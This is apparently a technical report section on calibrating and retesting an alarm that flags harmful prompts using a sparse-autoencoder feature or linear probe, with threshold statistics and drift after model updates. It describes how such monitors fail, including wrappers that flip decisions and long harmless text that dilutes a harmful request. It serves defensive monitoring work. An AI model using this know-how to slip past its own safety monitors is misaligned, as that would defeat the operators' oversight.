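Setting the threshold at the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation gave the best result for every combination except the one that required all 134 features, which blocked nothing. But the developers ranked settings by recall minus the false-positive rate, which ignores how rare harmful prompts are. On the invented service's traffic, the token vote would raise about 216,000 false alerts a day and 79 true ones. The ranking is little help in choosing a threshold rule for a false-positive rate of 0.041%. The poor rates may also be partly due to the choice of layer, since the developers trained their SAE on the model's first block, where features tend to be simple.

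A multiple of the standard deviation doesn't correspond to any particular false-positive rate. If activations followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of them would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. For an arbitrary distribution, the share above the mean plus $\gamma$ standard deviations can be as high as

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^2},$$

which is 10% for $\gamma = 3$. SAE features are far from normal because most of their activations are zero. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on 0.5% of harmless prompts and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.025 and its standard deviation about 0.35, so the rule with $\gamma = 3$ sets the threshold at about 1.08. Every firing is above that level, and the alarm flags the full 0.5%, or about 5,000 harmless prompts a day.

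A quantile rule controls the rate directly, but it can fail on a sparse feature. The refusal feature in the running example also fires on 0.5% of harmless prompts, so more than 99% of the calibration scores are zero, and so is their 99th percentile. If an operator uses that percentile as the threshold, the alarm described here flags every prompt, because it requires only an activation at or above the threshold. An alarm that required an activation above the threshold would still raise an alert whenever the feature fired, however weakly.

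The problem is worse if the operator computes the percentile over tokens. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The average feature therefore fired on fewer than one token in 112,000. Excluding the 65% of features that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, the average was about one in 39,000. Even the 99.99th percentile of such a feature's activation over tokens would be zero.

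The service should derive the percentile from its target false-positive rate. A rate of 0.041% corresponds to the 99.959th percentile over prompts, which falls among the strongest 8% of the feature's firings on harmless traffic. If the feature fires on fewer than 0.041% of harmless prompts, that percentile is zero, and the operator can alert on every firing. The operator should check how often the feature fires on the calibration set before applying any rule.

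ConceptGuard's strictest rule bases the threshold on the highest activation seen on harmless prompts. An operator who sets the threshold just above the maximum from 100,000 such prompts can expect a false-positive rate of around one in 100,000. But a single unusual prompt then determines the threshold, and that prompt could be a harmful one that the staff failed to remove. The maximum also tends to rise as the calibration set grows, so collecting more data tends to lower recall.

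### How many prompts a claim needs

In ConceptGuard's test, Llama Guard flagged no harmless prompts. The false-positive rates in the table are all multiples of 0.4 percentage points, which suggests a test on 250 harmless prompts. To see how much a clean result on 250 prompts establishes, suppose the true false-positive rate is $p$. The chance of no false alerts among $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

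$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 250 prompts the limit is 1.2%, so the clean result is compatible with about 12,000 false alerts a day at the invented service.

Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that observing no events does not show that an effect is absent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

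The same calculation works for recall, with missed harmful prompts in place of false alerts.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Prompts needed with no errors | Prompts needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | About 300 harmless | About 470 harmless |
| False-positive rate of at most 0.041% | About 7,300 harmless | About 11,600 harmless |
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 harmful | 46 harmful |
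| Recall of at least 99% | 299 harmful | 473 harmful |

Harmful prompts are harder to collect than harmless ones, even though fewer are needed. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, staff would have to read about 290,000 random prompts to find 29 harmful ones, and about three million to find 299. Hired attackers can supply them faster, but the result then applies to the kinds of prompts those attackers write. The refusal feature in the running example would almost certainly fail the 90% test. It does not fire on 15% of harmful prompts, so its chance of firing on all 29 is below 1%.

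The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. To claim a false-positive rate of 0.041% for Hindi prompts, the service needs about 7,300 harmless Hindi prompts with no false alerts. If it tests 7,300 mixed prompts and only 200 are in Hindi, a result with no false alerts puts an upper limit of about 1.5% on the rate for Hindi.

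### A guarantee for the chosen threshold

A threshold that triggers alerts on exactly 41 of 100,000 calibration prompts has about an even chance of exceeding the target false-positive rate on new traffic, because the calibration set is itself a random draw. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and for each one chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-positive rate of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

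Their remedy belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which puts a firm limit on one kind of error and then minimises the other. An operator sorts the scores of $n$ harmless prompts from lowest to highest, uses the $k$-th as the threshold, and flags anything above it. If $F$ is the resulting false-positive rate on new prompts and $\alpha$ is the limit, then

$$P(F > \alpha) \leq \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\,\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

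The threshold is too low only if it lies below the level that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless prompts exceed. For that to happen, at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration prompts must fall below that level. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the sum is a binomial probability. The operator picks the smallest $k$ for which the sum is at most a chosen risk, such as 5%.

For a limit of 0.041% and a risk of 5%, this gives the following allowances.

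| Harmless prompts in the calibration set | Prompts above the threshold if the operator just matches the target | Prompts above the threshold with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 7,306 | 2 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 41 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 410 | 376 |

With 100,000 prompts, the service should therefore set its threshold so that 30 of them exceed it. A larger calibration set brings the share of prompts allowed above the threshold closer to the target, so the service loses less recall. With fewer than 7,306 prompts, the method can't guarantee the limit even if the threshold is the highest score seen. The rule of three gives the same minimum, because the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$ when $k = n$.

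The guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it would hold equally well for an SAE feature, an encoder score or a probe. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package that extends the method to several classes ranked by importance, makes the same point about its own threshold step. But Tong and colleagues assume that the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as future harmless prompts, and that none of them were used to build the scoring function. An operator who compares 20 features on the calibration set and keeps the best one breaks the second condition, and needs fresh prompts to set the threshold.

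Live traffic easily breaks the independence assumption. A business customer may send the same template thousands of times with only a name changed. If 100,000 prompts came from 5,000 accounts and all the prompts from each account scored alike, the sample would be only as informative as 5,000 independent prompts, which is fewer than the minimum. The service can sample one prompt from each account, but it must then give more weight to accounts that send more traffic. Sampling over several weeks helps account for daily and weekly patterns, but not for later changes in traffic.

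The exact zeros cause a smaller problem, because the formula gives the precise risk only for continuous scores. With many ties, it gives an upper limit on the risk, provided that the alarm flags only scores strictly above the chosen one. If the software flags scores at or above the threshold, the operator should enter a number slightly higher than the chosen score. Daily counts also vary randomly, so a true rate of exactly 0.041% would produce more than 410 false alerts on about half of days. To stay within the staff's capacity on most days, the service would have to aim for a rate of around 0.038%.

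An operator can also apply the method to harmful prompts, to limit misses. In one example, Tong and colleagues put the firm limit on missing the 60 observations, out of 6,365, that preceded a state-led mass killing. Limiting the alarm's misses to 10% requires at least 29 harmful prompts. But with the refusal feature, some of the 29 would almost certainly have an activation of zero, so the method would set the threshold at zero, and the alarm would have to flag every prompt to meet the limit.

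### Prompt length

Under max-pooling, longer prompts have more chances to raise a false alert. If the feature exceeds the threshold on each harmless token independently with probability $q$, a harmless prompt of $L$ tokens raises a false alert with probability $1-(1-q)^L$.

The middle column below uses the earlier illustrative rate of one false firing per 100,000 tokens. The last column assumes the same rate, but with the false firings in groups of ten, each within one prompt, as might happen when a document keeps returning to one subject.

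| Tokens in the prompt | False alerts, independent firings | False alerts, firings in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

Grouping lowers the rates considerably, but long prompts still raise far more false alerts than short ones. The formula can't predict how strongly real firings cluster, so the operator has to run real long prompts through the alarm.

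Long prompts can cause most false alerts even when they are rare. Suppose 99% of the service's prompts have 100 tokens, 1% have 100,000, and false firings are independent across tokens. To meet the overall target of 0.041%, the feature may wrongly exceed its threshold on only about one token in 2.6 million. The service would then wrongly flag about 0.004% of the short prompts and 3.7% of the long ones. Long prompts would cause about 373 of 410 false alerts a day, and a calibration set with only short prompts would not reveal them.

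The service could set a separate threshold for each range of prompt lengths. Each range then needs its own calibration set, and collecting 7,300 of the longest prompts may take weeks. If long prompts have a higher threshold, an attacker can avoid the lower one by pasting a short harmful request into a long harmless document. The service can test for this by adding harmless text to its harmful requests and measuring recall again.

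Developers who train their own probes can also redesign them for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax designs classified long prompts more accurately than probes that average over the whole prompt, though they describe training on long prompts as a difficult engineering problem even with good infrastructure. A single SAE feature's weights are fixed, so an operator can change only how the alarm combines the activations and where it sets the threshold.

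### What weaker activations add

Lowering the threshold adds the feature's weaker firings to the alerts. Suppose the refusal feature's firings in one day divide as follows (the figures are illustrative).

| Highest activation in the prompt | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| 4 to 8 | 27 | 380 | 6.6% |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 690 | 0.6% |
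| Above 0 but below 2 | 4 | 3,900 | 0.1% |

A threshold of 4 gives 487 alerts, a recall of 77% and a precision of about 16%. Lowering it to 2 would catch four more harmful prompts but add 690 false alerts. A threshold of 8 would raise precision to 63% but miss half of the harmful prompts.

The main evidence that weak firings are less specific in real SAEs is the two-year-old rating experiment by Templeton and colleagues described earlier. It covered about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The researchers picked features that were easy to interpret, so the result may not apply to a typical feature, or to one for an abstract concept like refusal.

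Researchers have suggested several explanations for a feature's weak activations, with different consequences for an alarm. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present. A lower threshold would then add doubtful cases, including some disguised harmful requests worth reading. Or the feature might fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, so a lower threshold would mostly add harmless prompts such as chemistry homework and crime fiction. Overlap with other features could also cause weak activations unrelated to the concept. Or people may have misunderstood what the feature represents, and the error may show only at low activations. An operator can get some idea of which explanation applies by reading 50 prompts from each activation range.

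Templeton and colleagues considered very weak activations largely meaningless. They observed that setting these activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. An alarm that did this would miss any harmful prompts on which its feature fires only weakly, which would lower the highest recall that any threshold could achieve.

More recent work has not settled what activation strength means. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features for statistical analysis of text, calls strength poorly understood and by default records only whether a feature is present. *From What to How* (2025) found that SAE features with higher peak activations tended to be easier to interpret. However, it studied CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and compared different features, so it doesn't show whether a single feature's strong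 firings are more reliable than its weak ones.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that earlier methods of checking a feature's explanation don't test whether the explanation distinguishes high activations from low ones. It proposes giving a language model the explanation and three texts, one each from the feature's low, medium and high ranges, and asking it to rank the texts by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. An operator could run this test with the description "requests for help with something harmful". If the language model does little better than guessing, the description gives no reason to expect more harmful prompts at higher activations, and the operator would have to check for that using labelled prompts from each range.

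## Retesting when prompts or the model change

An operator sets the alert threshold using one model and one sample of traffic, and both later change. Users bring new kinds of prompts, engineers edit the template around each request, and the developer releases a new version of the model. Even if the alarm still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before, the old threshold may now miss too many harmful prompts or flag too many harmless ones.

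Five invented scores show how this can happen. The alert threshold is 5, and a prompt at or above it raises an alert.

| Prompt | Original score | All scores 1 higher | All scores 1.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Harmless B | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Harmless C | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Harmful D | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harmful E | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| False alerts | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
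| Harmful prompts caught | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so AUROC is 5/6. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these comparisons, so AUROC stays the same, but the threshold is still 5. If the scores rise, harmless prompt C triggers a false alert. If they fall, the alarm misses every harmful prompt, and an operator who looked only at false alerts would see no problem.

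Strict thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts than loose ones. If harmless scores followed a normal distribution, raising them all by half a standard deviation would roughly double a 10% false-positive rate, to 22%. The invented service's target rate of 0.041% would rise more than fivefold, to 0.22%, or about 2,200 false alerts a day instead of 410. SAE features aren't normally distributed, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

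### New text around the same request

Many prompt changes alter only the text around the request. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how SAE features respond to such changes. They used 27 published SAEs from eight language models and 1,000 ordinary English prompts, such as a sentence about buying tickets for a jazz concert. They changed each prompt in six ways, with 15 variants of each change. In every variant, they read the activations at the same word, the last word of a phrase they had left unchanged.

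For each prompt and type of change, they looked for features that moved in a consistent direction. The 15 variants came from five recipes, and a feature had to respond to at least four of them, with at least 80% of its responses in one direction. They kept up to 20 of the features that moved most and averaged the sizes of their movements.

In all 27 SAEs, added context and wrappers moved features more than small edits to the wording or punctuation did. The selected features moved in the expected direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features. A wrapper that consistently moves a feature up acts more like the constant shift in the table of scores than one that moves it up on some prompts and down on others, where the effects on the number of alerts might partly cancel.

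The added text seems to work by influencing later tokens. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added text in Pythia, one of the smaller models, the movement fell to less than a tenth of the original.

Mei and Ma then tested whether such changes affect safety decisions. They took 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, from the WildGuard project's dataset, trained two classifiers on 1,200 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. One classifier used SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and the other used SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. Each weighted several hundred features. Mei and Ma set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation prompts, then kept the weights and threshold fixed. The last two columns below show how many of the classifiers' decisions changed when the prompts changed.

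| Change to the prompt | Feature movement (average = 1) | Active features in common | Decisions changed, Gemma | Decisions changed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | 1.47 | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting task in front | 1.34 | 36% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction on how to respond | 1.20 | 39% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Format wrapper, such as a label | 1.16 | 38% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
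| Extra punctuation | 0.53 | 69% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Substituted words, such as another name | 0.31 | 78% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

The third column gives the share of features active on both versions of a prompt, out of all those active on either. When the change was an unrelated sentence, most of these features were active on only one version. AUROC still stayed above 0.90 for both classifiers under every change, so they continued to rank prompts well, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of decisions flipped.

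How far features move poorly predicts how many decisions flip. On Llama, extra punctuation flipped slightly more decisions than the format wrapper, although it moved features only about half as much. A feature's movement flips a decision only if the classifier gives weight to that feature and the prompt was close enough to the threshold to cross it. A prompt's original distance from the threshold predicted well whether the classifier would repeatedly get its variants wrong, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama. An operator can therefore get an early idea of the risk by counting the prompts just above or below the alert threshold.

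The flips include changes in both directions, so the percentages are neither false-positive rates nor miss rates. In Gemma, context and wrappers pushed both harmless and harmful prompts toward a "harmful" verdict compared with the small edits, which suggests more false alerts. Even on unchanged test prompts, the thresholds produced false-positive rates of 7.3% and 6.0%, above their 5% target. The test contained only about 150 harmless prompts, so chance could explain that gap.

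Mei and Ma didn't test an alarm based on a single feature. Such an alarm can't average out movements across hundreds of features, and single features often fail on paraphrases, as described earlier. Max-pooling might help, since it covers every token instead of one. Suppose a business customer of the invented service puts a new wrapper around 10,000 harmless prompts a day, and 4% of them now raise an alert. Those 400 false alerts would use up nearly the whole daily allowance.

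### Longer prompts and alarming subjects

Prompt length was the main difficulty in Google's study of probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts did not generalize well to long ones. Developers train on short prompts because these take less compute, but users paste in whole documents and code bases.

Harmless tokens dilute an average score, and giving harmful tokens more weight only delays the problem. If a probe gives one harmful token 148 times the weight of any other token, that token has about 60% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt. In a 10,000-token prompt it has only about 1.5%, so the harmless text dominates the score. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design avoids this dilution by taking maxima instead of averages. They also tested probes on multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and concluded that the new design handles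 long prompts but that broader reliability also requires varied training data. They report that these findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. An operator who uses an existing SAE feature can't retrain it on varied data, so every retest should include long prompts and conversations.

A change in subject can also produce false alerts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The training set was XSTest's 450 prompts, in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Each probe used its default threshold, a 50% estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe. Tsatsos then applied the probes to prompts from other sources.

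| New test prompts | Share flagged by the four probes |
|---|---|
| 655 toxic prompts | 59% to 81% |
| 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful | 29% to 42% |
| 500 ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |

The first two sets come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, and use the labels from its moderation process. The probes rarely flagged ordinary instructions, so a test on those prompts alone would have made them look safe to deploy. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. If a news story brought the invented service 2,000 extra harmless questions about poisons in a day and the alarm flagged 29% of them, the staff would receive 580 false alerts, more than they can read.

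When Tsatsos used labelled data to set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those received lower scores. Recall measured on one set of harmful prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of recall on another.

### A new version of the model

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on text from its larger R1 model. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so the probes could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. But at the same default threshold, the share of harmless prompts that sound harmful that they flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the reasoning models.

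Shire and Kim (2026) studied this kind of failure in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes on harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. Then they replaced each model with its successor and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests.

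The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows seven of the tests.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
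| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, between two training stages | 0.78 | 83%, 78% | 0.987, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple is 17.4 rather than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over many random splits of the data. Recall also rose, so the probe caught more harmful prompts but produced 15 times as many false alerts. In the last row the opposite happened, and recall halved. This failure is harder to notice in operation because staff would just receive fewer alerts.

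Most of the large increases came from updates that a running chat service would not typically make. Eight of the ten came from a group of nine tests that started from a base model, mostly replacing it with a chat model, and fed both models raw prompts without a chat template. The other group consists mainly of updates to models already trained to follow instructions, and three of its nine tests crossed the limits of double or half. The two groups also differ in data and prompt format, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper from October 2026 that also found smaller threshold drift when the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions. Even so, a one-in-three chance of a large change is a good reason to retest.

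Safety fine-tuning may be especially disruptive to a harm detector. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a general dataset and on a safety dataset, for the same number of steps each. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. Further training did not increase the drift. Each result comes from one training run, so the exact ratios aren't reliable, but the results show that even a short fine-tune can move a threshold's false-positive rate far from its target.

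The false-positive rate can also change substantially for one kind of prompt while the overall rate stays fairly stable. When Phi-3.5 mini replaced Phi-3 mini, the overall false-positive rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, 2.2 times as often. People with legitimate reasons to write such prompts, such as toxicology students and security professionals, could have noticed the increase.

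### Which checks find the drift

For most of the updates, the average score of harmless prompts and the spread of their scores explain the change. With mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, Shire and Kim moved each old score $s$ to

$$\mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counted how many of the moved scores reached the threshold. In 63 tests for which they had registered their predictions in advance, this gave the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. Adjusting only the mean did so in 73%. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it explains the drift but can't forecast it.

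The same two numbers provide a check that needs no new labels. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and, treating the scores as normally distributed, estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one:

$$G = \frac{P\!\left(Z \geq (T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{P\!\left(Z \geq (T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)},$$

where $T$ is the threshold and $Z$ a standard normal variable. Suppose the old scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 2.33, and the new scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The estimated rate goes from 1% to 6.4%, so $G$ is about 6.4. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

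Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from their first group. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check after the update | Damaged cases found | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
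| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

An operator who monitored AUROC would have missed almost all the damage. A general statistical test flagged nearly all of it, but also flagged almost half of the harmless changes. The direct count did about as well as the estimate, and it suits an SAE feature better because the estimate assumes a normal distribution, whereas most of a feature's activations are zero. The count's errors are understandable because, with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts lie above the threshold.

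Comparing the internals of the two models cannot replace retesting. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard measure of activation similarity stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer tested, but the false-positive rate tripled. Tsatsos measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated between base models and their successors. The angle ranged from 17 to 35 degrees and had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

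### Resetting the threshold

Since the ranking survives, resetting the threshold can be enough to correct the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that 1% of them reached. In all nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate on other prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels and no change to the probe. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe failed in much the same way, and a new threshold corrected it in much the same way.

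Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the recall. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. It was 79% in between because the threshold had become far too permissive.

The operator must keep the stored prompts themselves, because old scores can't be converted into new ones. The prompts should come from the same population as the live traffic. At the hypothetical service's target of 0.041%, 1,000 prompts would be too few, since the minimum calculated earlier is about 7,300.

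An operator who has stored no prompts can reset the threshold using live traffic, keeping the flagged share constant, but this can reduce recall if the harmful share of traffic rises. Shire and Kim tested a version in which the threshold keeps its rank among unlabelled prompts. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, harmful prompts took up most of the places above the threshold, and recall fell to between about 20% and 32%.

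### What an SAE adds to the problem

Shire and Kim tested probes on raw activations, almost all of them linear, but did not test SAE features. There is good reason to expect similar drift in SAE features, because a feature's encoder score is also a weighted sum of activations plus a bias, and its weights were also fitted to the old model.

The SAE cutoff can make the damage worse. Suppose the five scores at the start of this section are encoder scores, and the SAE sets any score below 2.8 to zero. In the original column, only harmless prompt A has an activation of zero. When all the scores fall by 1.5, harmful prompt D drops from 4 to 2.5 and its activation becomes zero, like those of harmless prompts A and B. AUROC then falls from 0.83 to 0.67. A linear probe with the same scores could catch both harmful prompts again at a threshold of 2.5, with one false alert. With the SAE feature, no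 threshold above zero can catch prompt D.

Resetting the alert threshold on harmless prompts wouldn't reveal this loss. If the feature fires less often after an update, the false-positive rate falls too, and the operator can lower the threshold until the rate is back on target. The highest recall the feature can reach may still have dropped, and the operator can only find out by testing on harmful prompts.

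Two other parts of an SAE can go out of date. One is the TopK step, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features. A model update can turn off the refusal feature by raising other features' scores above its score. The other is the constant that some SAEs use to rescale activations, which was calculated on the old model. If the new model's activations are typically 20% larger, the rescaled activations will typically be 20% too large.

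Researchers have mostly tested whether an SAE trained on one model can still reconstruct the activations of another. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict text survived. On the chat version of Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of that ability, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. But the base model's SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (61% compared with 69%) and had more features active on an average token (126 compared with 101). These differences are more relevant to an alarm than the text-prediction scores, because an alarm depends on exactly when a feature fires.

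Transfer also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for Gemma 2B. A smaller project, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, likewise found that transfer worked for Mistral 7B but failed for Gemma 2B. It also suggests that some individual features may transfer even when the SAE as a whole does not.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. According to Tsatsos's summary, SAEs from base models reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The old features remained relevant but fired in different patterns. Galichin and colleagues recommend monitoring how existing features drift after fine-tuning, and an alarm's operator needs to do this. A brief search found no test that kept an SAE feature's alert threshold fixed across a model update and measured the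 false-positive rate, so the size of the problem for SAE alarms is unknown.

The operator could try translating the new model's activations into the old model's space before passing them to the old SAE. Shire and Kim tried this for probes, with maps fitted on the same prompts in both models. AUROC held up, but with one of the two kinds of map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test. With the other, it missed by that much in six of nine tests in the first group and four of nine in the second. The operator would therefore still need to check the threshold. Training a new SAE on the new model avoids the mismatch, but the operator would then have to search for a refusal feature again.

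### A retest schedule

Before the first update, the operator should prepare three collections: random harmless traffic, harmless prompts that sound harmful, and harmful requests in varied wordings, languages and formats. The collections should include long prompts and whole conversations. Their harm labels remain valid after a model update because they describe only the requests. Records of whether the model refused must be redone, since a new version may answer requests that the old one declined. Software can collect the new replies, and staff need to read only those that are hard to classify.

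| What changed | What to rerun | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, system prompt or a customer's wrapper | All three collections in the new format | None |
| New language, product or type of user | Threshold on fresh traffic, and recall on harmful requests of the new kind | Yes, for the harmful requests and the highest-scoring fresh prompts |
| Longer prompts or conversations | False-positive rate by length, and recall with harmless text added | None, if the stored prompts cover the new lengths |
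| Hardware, numerical precision or SAE software | Activations and alerts on a few hundred stored prompts | None |
| Fine-tuning or a new model version, same SAE | All three collections, then reset the threshold and measure recall again | None for harm; new records of refusals |
| New SAE | Choice of feature, recall ceiling, threshold and all later tests | None for harm, but fresh prompts for setting the threshold |
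| Nothing known | Alert counts daily, and a fresh traffic sample monthly | Only for the highest-scoring fresh prompts |

Hardware changes are probably the least worrying. When Shire and Kim moved the same Mistral model to a different type of graphics processor, the activations at most layers were no longer identical, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%. A small test is still worthwhile because moving to new hardware might also change the SAE software, which carries the risks described earlier for Llama Scope.

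The operator should run the tests on an updated model before it receives any live traffic. Suppose the invented service has 100,000 stored harmless prompts, of which 41 exceed the threshold on the old model and 130 on the new one. The new model would produce about 1,300 false alerts a day, so the operator resets the threshold using half of the prompts and checks the result on the other half. The operator then runs the 300 harmful requests. If the feature used to fire on 85% of them and now fires on 84%, the update can go ahead with the new threshold. If it now fires on only 60%, resetting the threshold can't help, and the operator has to find another feature, add a different detector or delay the update.

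Between updates, the daily number of alerts is the easiest signal to monitor. With an average of 487 alerts a day, the count would vary by up to about 44 in either direction on most days by chance alone, and real traffic varies more. A lasting rise could mean more attacks or more false alerts, and reading a sample of the alerts will show which. A lasting fall is harder to interpret, because reviewers see fewer alerts whether attacks have declined or the alarm is failing.

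The operator can separate those two cases by sending the same 30 harmful prompts through the live system every day. The model's activations on a given prompt should hardly vary from day to day, so the same prompts should raise alerts each time. If 23 raised alerts yesterday and only 15 do today, something in the system has changed, regardless of any change in traffic. This test needs no new labels, and it checks the software, the template and the SAE together.

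Someone trying to evade the alarm may succeed without causing any change these checks detect, so the schedule doesn't replace regular adversarial testing. The stored harmless prompts also go out of date as users change. Replacing a tenth of them with fresh traffic every month would renew most of the collection within about two years and leave enough overlap to compare each retest with the last.

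## Comparing the feature with a linear probe and other detectors

Even if a refusal feature passes all these tests, a simpler detector may catch more and so be the better choice. The main alternative is a linear probe trained on the same activations. Others need no access to activations, such as a classifier that uses only the prompt or a count of the model's own refusals.

In principle, a single feature can't beat the best possible linear probe. If the alert threshold is above the feature's JumpReLU cutoff, a linear probe with the feature's encoder weights and bias would raise the same alerts. With enough representative examples, training should find weights at least as good. But in practice, training examples are scarce and differ from live traffic, so a probe may learn a shortcut from them that the feature avoids. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

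### What a fair comparison needs

The feature and the linear probe should read the same layer of the same model and combine tokens in the same way. The operator should use the same labelled examples to choose the feature and to train the probe. The operator should also compare them at the same false-positive rate, because any detector catches more harmful prompts when it flags more prompts overall.

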